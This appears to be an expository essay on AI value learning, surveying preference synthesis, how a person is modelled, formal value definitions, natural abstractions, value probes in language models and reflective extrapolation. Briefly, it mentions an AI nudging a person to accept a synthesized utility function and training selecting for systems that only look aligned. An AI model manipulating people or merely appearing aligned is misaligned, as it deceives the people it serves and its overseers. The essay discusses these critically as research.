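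He is more worried that people would reject whatever the synthesis produced. If a machine told Ana what she really prefers, she would probably answer "no", whatever it had said. This resembles a preference for rejecting any synthesized utility function, which no synthesis can satisfy. Armstrong points out that people who react this way object to having the result imposed on them, and not necessarily to the result itself. Because the utility function is constructed, Ana could take part in building it by helping to revise a first draft. He also raised the possibility that the AI might nudge her towards accepting it, but a reader thought this would destroy her trust if she found out. Letting her take part seems better, and it fits the agenda's premise, because if no fact makes the machine's version correct, her refusal isn't a mistake about a fact.

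### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) applied the idea to himself by ranking the *Star Wars* films, with *The Empire Strikes Back* first and *The Phantom Menace* last. He had no full order in his head beforehand and had to construct one from various arguments and comparisons. He thought that in another mood he would have constructed a substantially different order, though the quality of *The Empire Strikes Back* would still have been clear to him. This fairly illustrates what the agenda promises, which is a few firm judgments with a good deal of freedom between them, but Armstrong ranked the films by hand, so the example doesn't test whether a program could do it.

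By 2022 Armstrong had left the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for a company called Aligned AI, where he focused on the step that Dai had criticized. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, describes how the concepts that define an AI's goal can break down when the AI learns more about the world or gains new powers. Physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the new concept clearly developed from the old one. The concept of temperature developed into at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. An AI whose goals depend on human concepts has to extend those concepts when similar changes occur.

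Armstrong and his colleagues began with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad", so a program can score perfectly by using either the face or the word. They then give it pictures in which the word doesn't match the face. To do well on their benchmark, the program must detect the mismatch and produce several possible interpretations of its reward instead of one. A person or a further rule can then choose among them.

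Even simple images can be sorted by many different features. If the training images show a zero above a zero or a one above a one, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program can also sort the images by the upper left curve of a zero, or by any of hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong found that new, unlabeled images help to show which distinctions matter. If many of them show a zero above a one, that is evidence that the top and bottom digits are separate features. He said that ordinary training methods were enough to do this, which had not been obvious beforehand. He also said that his team was still writing up the method and hoped to extend it to agents that act. One target was CoinRun, a simple video game in which agents that were supposed to learn to find a coin instead learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been.

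These experiments bear on a real part of the agenda, because a partial preference is also a small sample that somebody has to extend. But the picture classifier has two sensible candidates that people can easily recognise. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, asked about a harder case, in which somebody wants a high bank balance. A contrary candidate fits all the evidence so far but implies that they will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. No compromise exists between two candidates that imply opposite preferences. Armstrong answered that the AI should ignore such flips unless something in the person's present wishes hints at one, just as scientists ignore theories in which the laws of nature change at some future date for no reason. He also acknowledged that people use their own judgment to see that the length of a blockchain is irrelevant. The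 AI would need that judgment too, so extrapolation also depends on normative assumptions.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong still denied that there is a "true essence of human value". Without one, he concluded, no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail by missing the target. One success he cites is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he thinks is fairly straight, although the people who wrote the phrase didn't intend it. The example is encouraging, but the people who call it a success already hold the extended value.

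He had also become less committed to one order of steps. Designers might extend ordinary preferences first and then fit them to the person's meta-preferences, or they might start with the meta-preferences. He said nobody really knew which would work better, and he now saw this as a question more for experiments than for theory.

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the whole synthesis on a real person. The closest method in common use is training chatbots on human comparisons. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, introduces the subject by asking which of two models wrote the better short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Developers collect many such answers and fit a score that agrees with as many of them as possible, much as Armstrong's rule does for Ana's evening. This shows that fitting one score to inconsistent comparisons is practical on a large scale.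 But the developers usually pool answers from many people, and they don't record the mental model behind each answer or whether the person would stand by it.

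## Do a person's values depend on how the person is modelled?

Armstrong's synthesis starts with the judgments in a person's mental models. Steiner starts a step earlier, with the choice of how to model the person. A human being is a collection of atoms that behaves like an agent only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and nothing in physics marks some of those atoms as wants. Preferences appear once someone chooses a simpler model that contains an agent who wants things, and different models of the same person can contain different wants. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in his sequence, Steiner concludes that even the exact state of his brain might be consistent with several inferences about what he wants.

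A modeller first has to decide which atoms to look at. niplav (2023) raises this problem for preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies preferences, by asking which physical structures have preferences and where they are. The modeller also has to choose a level of detail. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he has in mind a model in which dancing is one chunk of his day, like taking the bus. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, the model describes short-term sensations and covers only his body and the things touching it. A model that followed every atom would be useless, because it would imply that he wants whatever he does, or that he wants to obey the laws of physics.

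The model must also specify what the person could have done instead. Some sequence of movements that Steiner's body could make would presumably lead to a cure for cancer. He doesn't make them, and a model that ignored human limitations would imply that he doesn't care about curing cancer. Finally, the model must account for people who say different things on different days.

### Three models of one smoker

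Carla has tried to give up smoking six times in four years. Each time she bought nicotine patches and told her friends, but she was smoking again within a month, usually after an evening in a bar.

One model treats Carla as a single agent with a bias. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against what they describe as the dominant practice in the field, which is to treat human rationality as maximising the satisfaction of preferences. But the model explains Carla's relapses neatly. Suppose a cigarette gives her 3 units of pleasure now and does 5 units of harm to her health later, and she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. In the morning, she weighs tonight's cigarette as 1.5 units of pleasure against 2.5 of harm, so she resolves not to smoke it. In the bar, the pleasure counts in full, and she smokes it because 3 units of pleasure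 outweigh 2.5 of harm.

She could also be modelled as two agents sharing a body, one that wants health and one that wants relief. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* favours this kind of model for inner conflicts that keep shifting, and describes preferences as competing for influence over the person's thinking. Steiner doubts that most inner conflicts work this way. Someone torn between saving five people from a runaway trolley and not killing one person to do it doesn't strike an internal deal to pull the lever one way for a while and then the other. He pictures something like ten thousand overlapping models of a person, few of which resemble bargaining agents.

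In a third model, Carla has a plan to quit and a habit of smoking. Drinking coffee or sitting at a bar makes her light a cigarette automatically, much as a loud noise makes her flinch. Only the plan expresses what she wants.

All three models fit her record so far. They disagree once an AI can offer her something new.

| Model | What Carla values | A pill that ends the craving and the pleasure | A cigarette that does no harm |
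|---|---|---|---|
| One biased agent | Health, and to a lesser degree the pleasure of smoking | Worth taking, but she gives something up | Worth having |
| Two agents | Health for one, relief for the other | Depends on how much the agent that wants relief counts | Good for one and harmless to the other |
| A plan and a habit | Being free of cigarettes | Worth taking, at no cost | Worth nothing |

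More facts about Carla would help. If she often lights up without noticing and gets no pleasure from it, that supports the habit model. If she crosses town at midnight to find an open shop, her smoking seems much less automatic. But many smokers probably do both, and a scan of Carla's brain might partly fit all three descriptions.

The difficulty can arise even for a program whose code anyone can read. A robot might have to grip one object as a step in moving another into storage, and turn on the radio first. If its code wrongly lists the radio as a way of gripping the object, the music is a mistake. If the code instead lists enjoyment as a goal of that step, alongside gripping, this part of the robot seems to want the music. Someone who knows what "enjoyment" stands for in the code can therefore tell a false belief from a goal, but the code doesn't settle whether one part's goal counts as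 a goal of the robot. *Preferences in subpieces of hierarchical systems* considers a similar robot, assumes that its parts have no claims of their own, and looks for the goal of the whole when some parts do their jobs inefficiently.

If exactly one model of Carla were true but the AI didn't know which, it should gather evidence and weight each model by its probability. Steiner thinks several models can all be acceptable, in which case the AI need not combine them in this way. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams draws a parallel distinction in ethics between not knowing what one ought to do and there being no determinate answer.

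### Useful readings and real patterns

Some readings of Carla are still better than others. The intentional stance, Dennett's term for treating something as a rational agent in order to predict it, allows for several good readings and many bad ones. In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs and desires to a pattern in a noisy picture. The pattern is real if describing it takes less space than listing every dot, even if the description gets some dots wrong. Two people may see different patterns in the same picture because one of them accepts more errors to get a shorter description. Dennett thought that two accounts of a person's beliefs could differ in the same way, with no deeper fact to make one of them correct.

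Steiner suggests a similar measure, which scores a model by how much it helps to predict the person, minus how complicated it is. He calls a preference "competent" if assuming the person has it reliably predicts their behaviour in many situations. Carla's wish to stop smoking is competent because it explains the patches, the promises to friends and the six attempts to quit. A wish to support tobacco farmers would explain only her purchases.

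This measure isn't enough on its own, however. A model of Carla's nervous system might predict her best without containing any wants, so Steiner has to limit the search to "agent-shaped" models, which he admits he can't yet define precisely. He also points out that people can care deeply about something they are confused about, so a preference that predicts little may still be important. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* also makes usefulness the test, since there are endless ways to model a person's preferences. But a model that is useful for predicting Carla may not be the best for helping her. A forecaster doesn't need to choose between two readings that predict her equally well, but an AI has to decide whether to recommend the pill.

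The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi objected that Steiner's list of choices shows only that a good model of a person's beliefs and desires is hard to find or define, not that none exists. Shimi considered it uncontroversial and boring that no such model predicts a human perfectly. The interesting claim, he thought, would be that none comes close. Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the assumption that humans have a utility function that can serve as the standard for judging an AI. Shimi still found it confusing that Steiner called this assumption wrong when Steiner's arguments showed only that it was hard to apply.

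Shimi is right about the list, since one level of detail could still be best even though the modeller has to choose it. But Steiner's argument works even if good models exist, as long as several are about equally good and disagree about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already shows that many models that disagree in this way predict equally well. It remains unclear whether some sensible standard besides prediction would leave only one, as researchers who think human values form an objective pattern expect.

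### Modelling people the way they want

Steiner's own standard is that an AI should model people the way they want to be modelled, and should learn what they want from their words and actions. If Carla says that the craving is "the addiction, not me", that supports the habit model. If she says that she loves smoking and hates what it does to her lungs, the model of a single biased agent fits better. Her preferences about how she is modelled are meta-preferences in a slightly wider sense than usual, because they include preferences about how others interpret her. Steiner thinks people need no deep justification for wanting an AI to reason about them in a particular way.

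The rule is circular. Before the AI can treat Carla's remark about addiction as showing how she wants it to model her, it needs a model in which such remarks express what she wants. Steiner acknowledges that his account refers to itself and accepts this. He argues that any learner has to start somewhere, and that even learning from humans instead of from evolution is a choice of starting point.

How much the circularity matters depends on how the AI uses the answers. Suppose that Carla, when calm, wants her calm opinions to carry 90% of the weight, but during a craving she wants them to carry only 10%. An AI that currently gives her calm opinions weight x could average the two demands, using the same weights, to get a new weight of

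0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

If it repeats this step, x approaches 0.5 from any starting point. The circularity then does little harm, because the first guess stops mattering.

Now suppose that the AI obeys whichever side currently has more weight. Then x moves to 0.9 if it starts above 0.5, or to 0.1 if it starts below 0.5, and stays there. Either way, the AI concludes that Carla approves of how it models her. Averaging doesn't always avoid this problem. If calm Carla demands 100% for her calm opinions and craving Carla demands 0%, the new weight is x, so the AI concludes that Carla approves of whatever weight it started with.

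Steiner can accept two stable answers because he doesn't think one of them has to be true. But the AI still has to act, and approval is a weak test when the model determines whose approval counts. If a model treated everything Carla says as noise, her complaints about it would carry no weight, so it would never fail the test. Requiring the model to predict her behaviour would rule this one out, since what she says about quitting helps predict when she will buy patches. But that requirement would not obviously rule out a model that gives weight only to what she says when calm, or only to what she says during cravings. Designers who follow Steiner's rule are therefore still responsible for the model the AI starts with.

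### Formulas that fix the reading in advance

Steiner challenges anyone looking for true values to spell out how their procedure models humans, explain why that way of modelling them is good, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. Caspar Oesterheld, Vanessa Kosoy and June Ku have each proposed a procedure specific enough to examine in this way. An AI that used one of these procedures would not have to ask Carla how she wants it to model her.

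Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, imagines a world made of cells that change state according to fixed rules, like the grid in Conway's Game of Life. No cell is labelled as part of an agent. For an arrangement of cells s and a utility function u, Bayes' theorem gives

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked s. P(u) is how plausible u is as a goal before anyone looks at s, and it can be higher for simpler functions. The welfare of s is the average value that all possible utility functions assign to the history of the world, weighted by P(u | s). Oesterheld believes that only the physical structure exists, and that there is no real chooser or true utility function behind the estimate.

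The formula's result depends on how plausible each utility function is in advance. Suppose that only two are possible for Carla. One gives 1 to a life without cigarettes and 0 to a life with them, and the other does the reverse. Suppose also that a chooser who wanted her to quit would be three times as likely to pick a brain like hers as one who wanted her to smoke. If the two functions are equally plausible in advance, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the life without cigarettes comes out better for her. If the function that favours smoking is four times as plausible in advance, the weights are 3/7 and 4/7, and the life with cigarettes comes out better. Oesterheld calls these prior probabilities "ultimately subjective" and adds that philosophers still disagree about how to define a rational choice, which affects P(s | u).

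Oesterheld's formula does remove one of Steiner's choices, which is where Carla ends, because it adds up the welfare of every arrangement of cells at every moment. The formula depends on rocks and other irrelevant arrangements getting high probabilities only for utility functions that are indifferent to everything. But the sum includes Carla with her left shoe and Carla without it as two separate arrangements.

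Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, bases her definition on intelligence. Roughly, a person is intelligent with respect to a utility function U if few randomly chosen policies would do as well by U as the person does. Leaving aside her treatment of what the person believes, the weight of U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the person does),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U, and the random policies come from a distribution that favours simple ones.

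This deals well with the degenerate accounts from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe exactly what Carla does. A function that rewards exactly this behaviour is then about a million bits long, and the chance that a random policy matches it is about 1 in 2^1,000,000. The two cancel, so the function scores about 1. A function that rates everything Carla does as the worst possible choice scores even lower, because almost every random policy would do at least as well. If her wish for a healthy life takes 100 bits to describe and only one random policy in 2^130 would serve it as well as she does, it scores 2^30.

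But this result depends on the normative assumption that people are good at getting what they want. The formula can also count a regular weakness as a value. Suppose that adding "and a cigarette in the bar" to Carla's utility function takes another 20 bits. Her relapses now count as successes, so perhaps only one random policy in 2^170 would do as well as hers. The longer function scores 2^50 and beats the original. The more predictable her relapses are, the more strongly the formula supports the conclusion that she wants them.

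Ku's approach also looks inside the brain. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including adult human brains. The AI looks for a decision algorithm that matches the causal processes in a brain and best compresses the brain's behaviour, then uses that algorithm to attribute beliefs and values to the brain. This could distinguish between models that fit the same behaviour. If bar stools trigger Carla's smoking through a pathway that bypasses everything else she cares about, an algorithm with a separate habit matches her brain better than one that weighs pleasure against health. But a brain has causal structure at many levels of detail, from single cells to large networks, and an algorithm could match it at more than one level. Somebody has to decide what counts as a match, and how much longer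 an algorithm can be if it matches more closely.

So with each formula, the designers make most of the choice when they define its terms, such as the prior, the measure of simplicity or the standard for a match. A formula still has advantages, because other researchers can see what the designers chose, the same rule applies to everyone, and Carla can't change the rule in the middle of a craving. But a mistake in the formula would also apply to everyone.

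In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, a defender of Ku's approach sympathised with the worry that a programmed theory of ethics may be brittle. The defender proposed checking whether the theory matches people's own concept of "ought", and ideally giving it a way to correct itself. The formula would then be judged partly by people's own standards, which brings Ku's program close to Steiner's rule. If Carla objected that a formula had wrongly counted her relapses as wishes, her objection would be evidence against the formula, at least if she was calm when she made it.

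## Could human values be objective patterns that an AI can point to?

If different minds tended to form the same concepts of the world, and human values were among those concepts, an AI would learn what people value much as it learns what a tree is. Designers would then have much less to choose, because they would only have to point to the concept the AI had learned. This possibility is the most serious challenge to the idea that values have to be constructed.

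The challenge combines three claims. The weakest is that the concept of human values is natural, meaning many kinds of mind would form it. A stronger claim is that the concept has definite content in everyday cases, such as whether Beth should eat chili that would kill her. The strongest is that it also has definite content for futures unlike anything people have known. Evidence for one claim need not support the others.

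### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, works on what he calls the pointers problem. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he explains that people care about things like trees and windows and hardly at all about quantum field fluctuations. de Font-Reaulx defines an outcome that someone might value as a set of possible worlds, such as all the worlds in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Wentworth thinks human values can't take whole worlds as input, because nobody has one in their head. People instead value variables in their own models of the world, and an AI with a different model has to find out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in its own.

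*the pointers problem distilled* gives depression as an example. Doctors use the concept to explain a cluster of symptoms and predict what will help. An AI might track every symptom, and every link between them, without having a variable for depression. If Ana wants her brother's depression to lift, the AI has to work out what that would mean in terms of its own variables. It can't just aim for outcomes she rates highly, because she can rate only what she sees, and hiding her brother's misery would earn the same rating as ending it. Some variables in a person's model may correspond to nothing in the world. If Ana wants her grandmother's spirit to be at peace and there are no spirits, the AI won't learn how to help by making its own model more accurate.

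Wentworth hopes that such mismatches are rare. His natural abstraction hypothesis says that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, and that people mostly use these concepts. It also says that the concepts summarise the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference to someone across the field, but the tree's height and species may. Wentworth points out that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A learner with no idea which ways of sorting one-megabyte pictures were likely would have to consider them all, and would need about 2 to the power of a million examples. This shows that people share a bias towards certain concepts from infancy, but a mind built differently might have a different bias.

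### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth used the hypothesis to argue that ordinary training might produce an AI that pursues human values, though he put the chance at only about 10%. A simulation of every molecule in Ana's body would predict everything she does, so it would contain her values somewhere, but nobody could pick them out. Concepts are easier to find in neural networks. In many of them, a single neuron, or a simple pattern across a few neurons, responds to trees. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world would represent human values in a similarly simple way.

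The rest of the argument supposes that people rate an AI's answers, and that their ratings are a flawed guide to what they want. The AI could learn to predict the ratings by modelling the raters, mistakes included, or by using its existing concept of human values. If the ratings are too noisy for the AI to learn how the raters go wrong, the existing concept may be easier to use, and the AI would then end up with a better target than the one it was trained on. But the ratings also have to be good enough to single out that concept, and Wentworth warned that there may be no ratings that meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20% chance of working if the first step works, or 7 to 14% for the two together. He most expected it to fail because developers would keep whichever systems seemed to work, and so would select for systems that look aligned.

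Wentworth later said that almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He was confident that the inputs, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural concepts. He was much less confident that the values themselves are, since they vary across cultures far more than the category of trees does. The misreading is partly understandable, because the post applies the 70% to human values and not only to their inputs.

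This distinction greatly reduces his disagreement with Armstrong. If an AI shares Ana's concepts of Ben, the cinema and dancing, it can connect her partial preferences to the world, which is the grounding step that Armstrong's agenda leaves unsolved. The AI still has to decide how much her dislike of feeling self-conscious should count, so natural inputs would make preference synthesis easier but it would still be needed.

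One reader of *Alignment By Default* argued that "human values" could mean two things, neither of which makes a good target. It could mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, but the reader doubted he would recognise this even after seeing ten examples. Or it could mean whatever people mean by the phrase, which an AI can learn from text whether or not the concept is natural. The reader called that a mess of contradictions and expected an AI that maximised it to produce a lot of displays of virtue. Another, more favourable reader thought natural concepts would reduce how much data an AI needs to learn values. But the AI would still need some data, and an assumption about how the data relate to values.

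### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical account of when two minds can be sure of sharing a concept. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. Take two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. The variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

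P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy requires that either set of observations is enough to work out Λ, apart from a small error ε:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about Λ, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about one fair coin toss.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Carol, who has no idea how bent it is, tosses it 500 times in the morning and 500 times in the afternoon. She starts out expecting 250 heads in each session. If she gets 310 in the morning, she should expect about 310 in the afternoon too. But if she had known the 60% figure all along, she would expect 300 in the afternoon whatever happened in the morning, so the bias mediates between the sessions. The bias is also approximately redundant, because either session alone will usually give an estimate within two or three percentage points of the truth.

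Other variables meet only one of the conditions. A full record of the morning's tosses mediates, since someone who has it can learn nothing more from the morning, but nobody could reconstruct it from the afternoon's tosses. Whether the coin lands mostly heads is easy to tell from either session, but it doesn't mediate. "Mostly heads" could mean 55% or 95% heads, so the morning's count would still help Carol predict the afternoon.

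Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any variable that mediates is enough to work out any variable that is redundant. Roughly, any information that can be found in each of two sets of data must also be contained in whatever connects them. Their example uses two batches of 1,000 coin tosses, with every bias equally likely at the start. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first was mostly heads. It follows from the theorem that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

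Their main result gives the condition under which one agent's latent variables can be translated into another's. Suppose Ana and an AI divide some observations into the same two parts, make the same predictions about them, and each use latent variables that fully explain how the parts are connected. Ana can be sure that her variable can be worked out from the AI's, whatever variables the AI uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "only if" holds because the AI might use the complete record of either part as its latent variable. Ana's variable must therefore be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

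This guarantees that a translation exists, but Ana and the AI might not find it, because they would still have to work out which words or internal variables stand for which latents. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also applies only where Ana and the AI already make the same predictions, and a highly capable AI would presumably predict many things better than Ana.

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply the theorem to values, but its conditions suggest a test. One set of observations could be a person's choices between bets, and the other could be the prices they put on the same bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students usually priced the riskier bet higher, whichever bet they had chosen. Their prices are a poor guide to their choices, so "the bet a person prefers" fails the redundancy condition. People's ranking of a scream in a list of annoyances is a better candidate,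 because an arbitrary number changed their prices for it but not the ranking.

Even a variable that passes the test may not be a value. Ana's tendency to choose the cake could be a natural latent between her March and April lunches, because each month's lunches reveal it and it explains why the two months are alike. She and an AI could share this concept perfectly and still disagree about whether the tendency is a want or a weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because the theorem is about what predicts behaviour, not which of those predictors an AI should serve.

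### Value concepts inside language models

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, looked for ten values, including equality, curiosity and courage, inside six open language models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, they collected 800 short passages of abstract discussion, half about the value and half about something else, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score every word from 0 to 6 for relevance to that value. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the score from the model's internal activity.

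The probes were trained only on abstract discussion, but they also worked on stories. In one story, children spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic. A curiosity probe should respond to this story even though the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, the probe for the matching value responded more strongly than the others, both to stories and to written reasoning about decisions. Zhang and colleagues also pushed the models' internal activity in the direction a probe had found. This changed how relevant the models rated a value to a story, and which of two actions they chose.

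The same push had no effect on judgments about abstract passages, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. Their method could also explain the result, because the models' confidence about the abstract passages was already so high that a push could change little, and the researchers had removed stories with equally high confidence. Other AI models confirmed the relevance of the stories, so the results mainly show that models agree with one another about what counts as equality or courage. All of these models had learned from human writing, and a mind that had never read any would be a much better test of whether these concepts are natural.

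Having a concept of fairness is also different from recognising that fairness explains somebody's choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognise the values behind choices. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. A good assistant should infer that the patient wants explanations, not that they want family doctors.

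In the benchmark, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. The user might always prefer an AI system that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then predicts whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding system that writes informally or a justice-promoting one that writes formally. Across about 105,000 answers, the nine models chose the option that matched the user's deeper value, in this example avoiding harm, only 30% of the time on average. Every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. More examples made almost no difference. The smaller version of a model did better than the larger one in three of five comparisons.

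| Instructions to the model | Predictions that followed the deeper value |
|---|---|
| Predict the user's choice | 30% |
| Reason step by step first | 25% |
| Generalise from the deeper value | 33% |

The models did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options expressed. So the main obstacle seems to be inferring the value from the choices, which a value learner has to do. But the newest model they tested dates from April 2025, and current models may do better.

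It is also unclear whether 30% is a bad score. Writing style predicts the user's earlier choices as well as the value does, so the examples don't determine which answer is correct. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based choice is not always the reasonable prediction. People in their validation study predicted that choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them what the user valued, so the result doesn't show how well people would do if they had to infer it. The benchmark assumes that moral principles matter more to people than style does, which is a sensible normative assumption, but the models didn't apply it unprompted.

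The benchmark also provides evidence on whether AI systems converge. Wentworth and Lorell argue that they largely do, citing Huh and colleagues' *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) and the fact that engineers can often merge separate networks into one that works. In the benchmark, pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time, compared with the roughly 58% expected if each model independently followed the value 30% of the time. The models were therefore alike, even across developers, but mostly in preferring the shallow feature, so different AI systems can agree on a pattern that isn't the one people care about.

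### Defining human values by evolution

Evolution might help specify what "values" means. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes to define human values by the moral intuitions that people share because they evolved in similar ways. Biologists could then study what those intuitions are and why people have them, and predict when they will misfire, as they may in conditions unlike those in which humans evolved. The proposal does not assume that people want whatever evolution selected for, because it starts from how people judge rather than how many descendants they leave.

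This definition would settle some questions, because people intuitively disapprove of incest, favour fairness and firmly oppose an AI killing everyone. But in the proposal, these intuitions rank outcomes only approximately and partially, so a great many utility functions are compatible with them. They give little guidance on subjects far from ancestral life, such as the geography of Jupiter's moons. An AI also couldn't use them to decide whether Ana's wish for cake should outweigh her wish to be healthy, since both wishes have evolutionary origins.

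Whether AI systems deserve moral consideration is a new case for the proposal, which concedes that people's current intuitions about it are unclear. The proposal then argues that giving AI systems such consideration would be maladaptive, and predicts that a future human species that had evolved alongside well-behaved AI would refuse it. That may be good practical advice, but it is based on what would help humans survive and on the intuitions of people who don't exist, so the proposal has gone beyond the intuitions that were supposed to define human values.

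Many of people's values also come from their upbringing and surroundings. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) sets out a framework for how culture shapes the values people acquire. A definition limited to evolved values that everyone shares would leave out much of what distinguishes one person's values from another's. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise the opposite worry, that an evolutionary origin may be a reason to distrust a value. They argue that almost any approach to alignment must deal with such arguments. Someone who learns that she favours her own group because this once helped her ancestors may want to favour it less. An AI can't determine from the biology whether to serve her original preference or her revised one.

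### Everyday cases and strange futures

There is fairly good evidence that values have natural inputs, but much weaker evidence that "human values" is itself a natural concept, because researchers have found value concepts only in systems that learned them from people.

Values have definite content in some everyday cases. Almost any reasonable way of reading Beth's wants implies that she shouldn't eat the chili, and almost everyone wants to avoid pain and keep their friends. An AI could discover this much without its designers choosing a rule. But the same methods don't settle Ana's lunch, or which bet a student prefers. The definite part is an incomplete set of comparisons, similar to what Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves.

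There is hardly any support for this idea in strange futures, and the mathematics of natural latents suggests why. Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how the things it connects vary together, and technology can change that. At present, Ben's body, memories and personality stay together, so Ana can use any of them to tell whether Ben is there. Suppose a machine could one day run a copy of his memories and personality after his body died. His memories would then suggest that Ben was still there, while his body would suggest that he wasn't. The concept "Ben" would no longer meet the redundancy condition, and the fact that it once did wouldn't show which part Ana cares about.

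In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Wentworth about a milder case: whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth replied that whales lie near the edge of both groups. It makes sense to think of them as fish when studying body shape and as mammals when studying genes. This answer doesn't help with the copy of Ben. Biologists can choose the grouping that suits their purpose, but an AI deciding whether to keep the copy running would first have to know what Ana wants the concept for.

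## Should a value learner use people's quick answers or their reflected judgments?

An AI that has to decide whether to keep the copy of Ben running could ask Ana. Her immediate answer might differ from the one she would give after a year of reading about personal identity. If nothing settled the matter before anyone asked, her later answer isn't automatically more accurate. Armstrong's synthesis relies on quick answers. Two older proposals, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's indirect normativity, rely on what people would say after far more thought than anyone has time for.

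### Short questions and very long thoughts

Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals take a person only a short way from her present experience. A question can ask her to imagine that she and her family are in space, but it can't include ten pages about life there, because the description could shape her answer. He thinks long conversations can create preferences a person didn't have before, and that more interaction can create more extreme ones. If a question sets off a long chain of reasoning, the procedure treats the answer as a mixture of several preferences.

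The period a value learner covers also matters. A synthesis of Ana's preferences over one afternoon may give too much weight to a passing mood, while one over ten years leaves time for her values to drift or for somebody to manipulate them. Armstrong has the same worry about a hypothetical person who reflects for a very long time. Her views might keep changing, and she might end up with one only because she stopped reflecting at that point.

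Yudkowsky also expected that extrapolation would sometimes give unclear results, and proposed three measures of the problem. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. He wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes converge.

In 2012, Christiano tried to turn a similar idea into a mathematical definition. It starts with a precise model of a person's brain and places that person in a simulated environment with enormous computing power and plenty of time. The person then writes down a utility function, which becomes the AI's goal. The AI doesn't have to run this process, because it can act on its best estimate of what the person would write. The person in the simulation would also choose the formula for combining preferences, which Armstrong leaves to the designers.

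The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example of what reflection can add. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He would sincerely express all three opinions if asked short questions. If he had to give one up, he would decide that there is a difference after all. Combining his quick answers might instead produce a compromise that he would reject as soon as he thought about it.

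### Who is the fully informed adviser?

Philosophers have long discussed proposals like these as ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. Her present desires give no reason to offer her any, but an adviser who knew how much she would like it would recommend it.

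In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out two doubts that the philosopher Connie Rosati raised about such advisers. First, the adviser may care about things that the actual person does not. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to see how much this hurts them. Her adviser needs that empathy to be fully informed, but she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. Second, Rosati doubts that a single adviser could compare very different lives. Fully appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different kind of character from fully appreciating a life of cheerful insensitivity. An adviser who could do both might have no stable character on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

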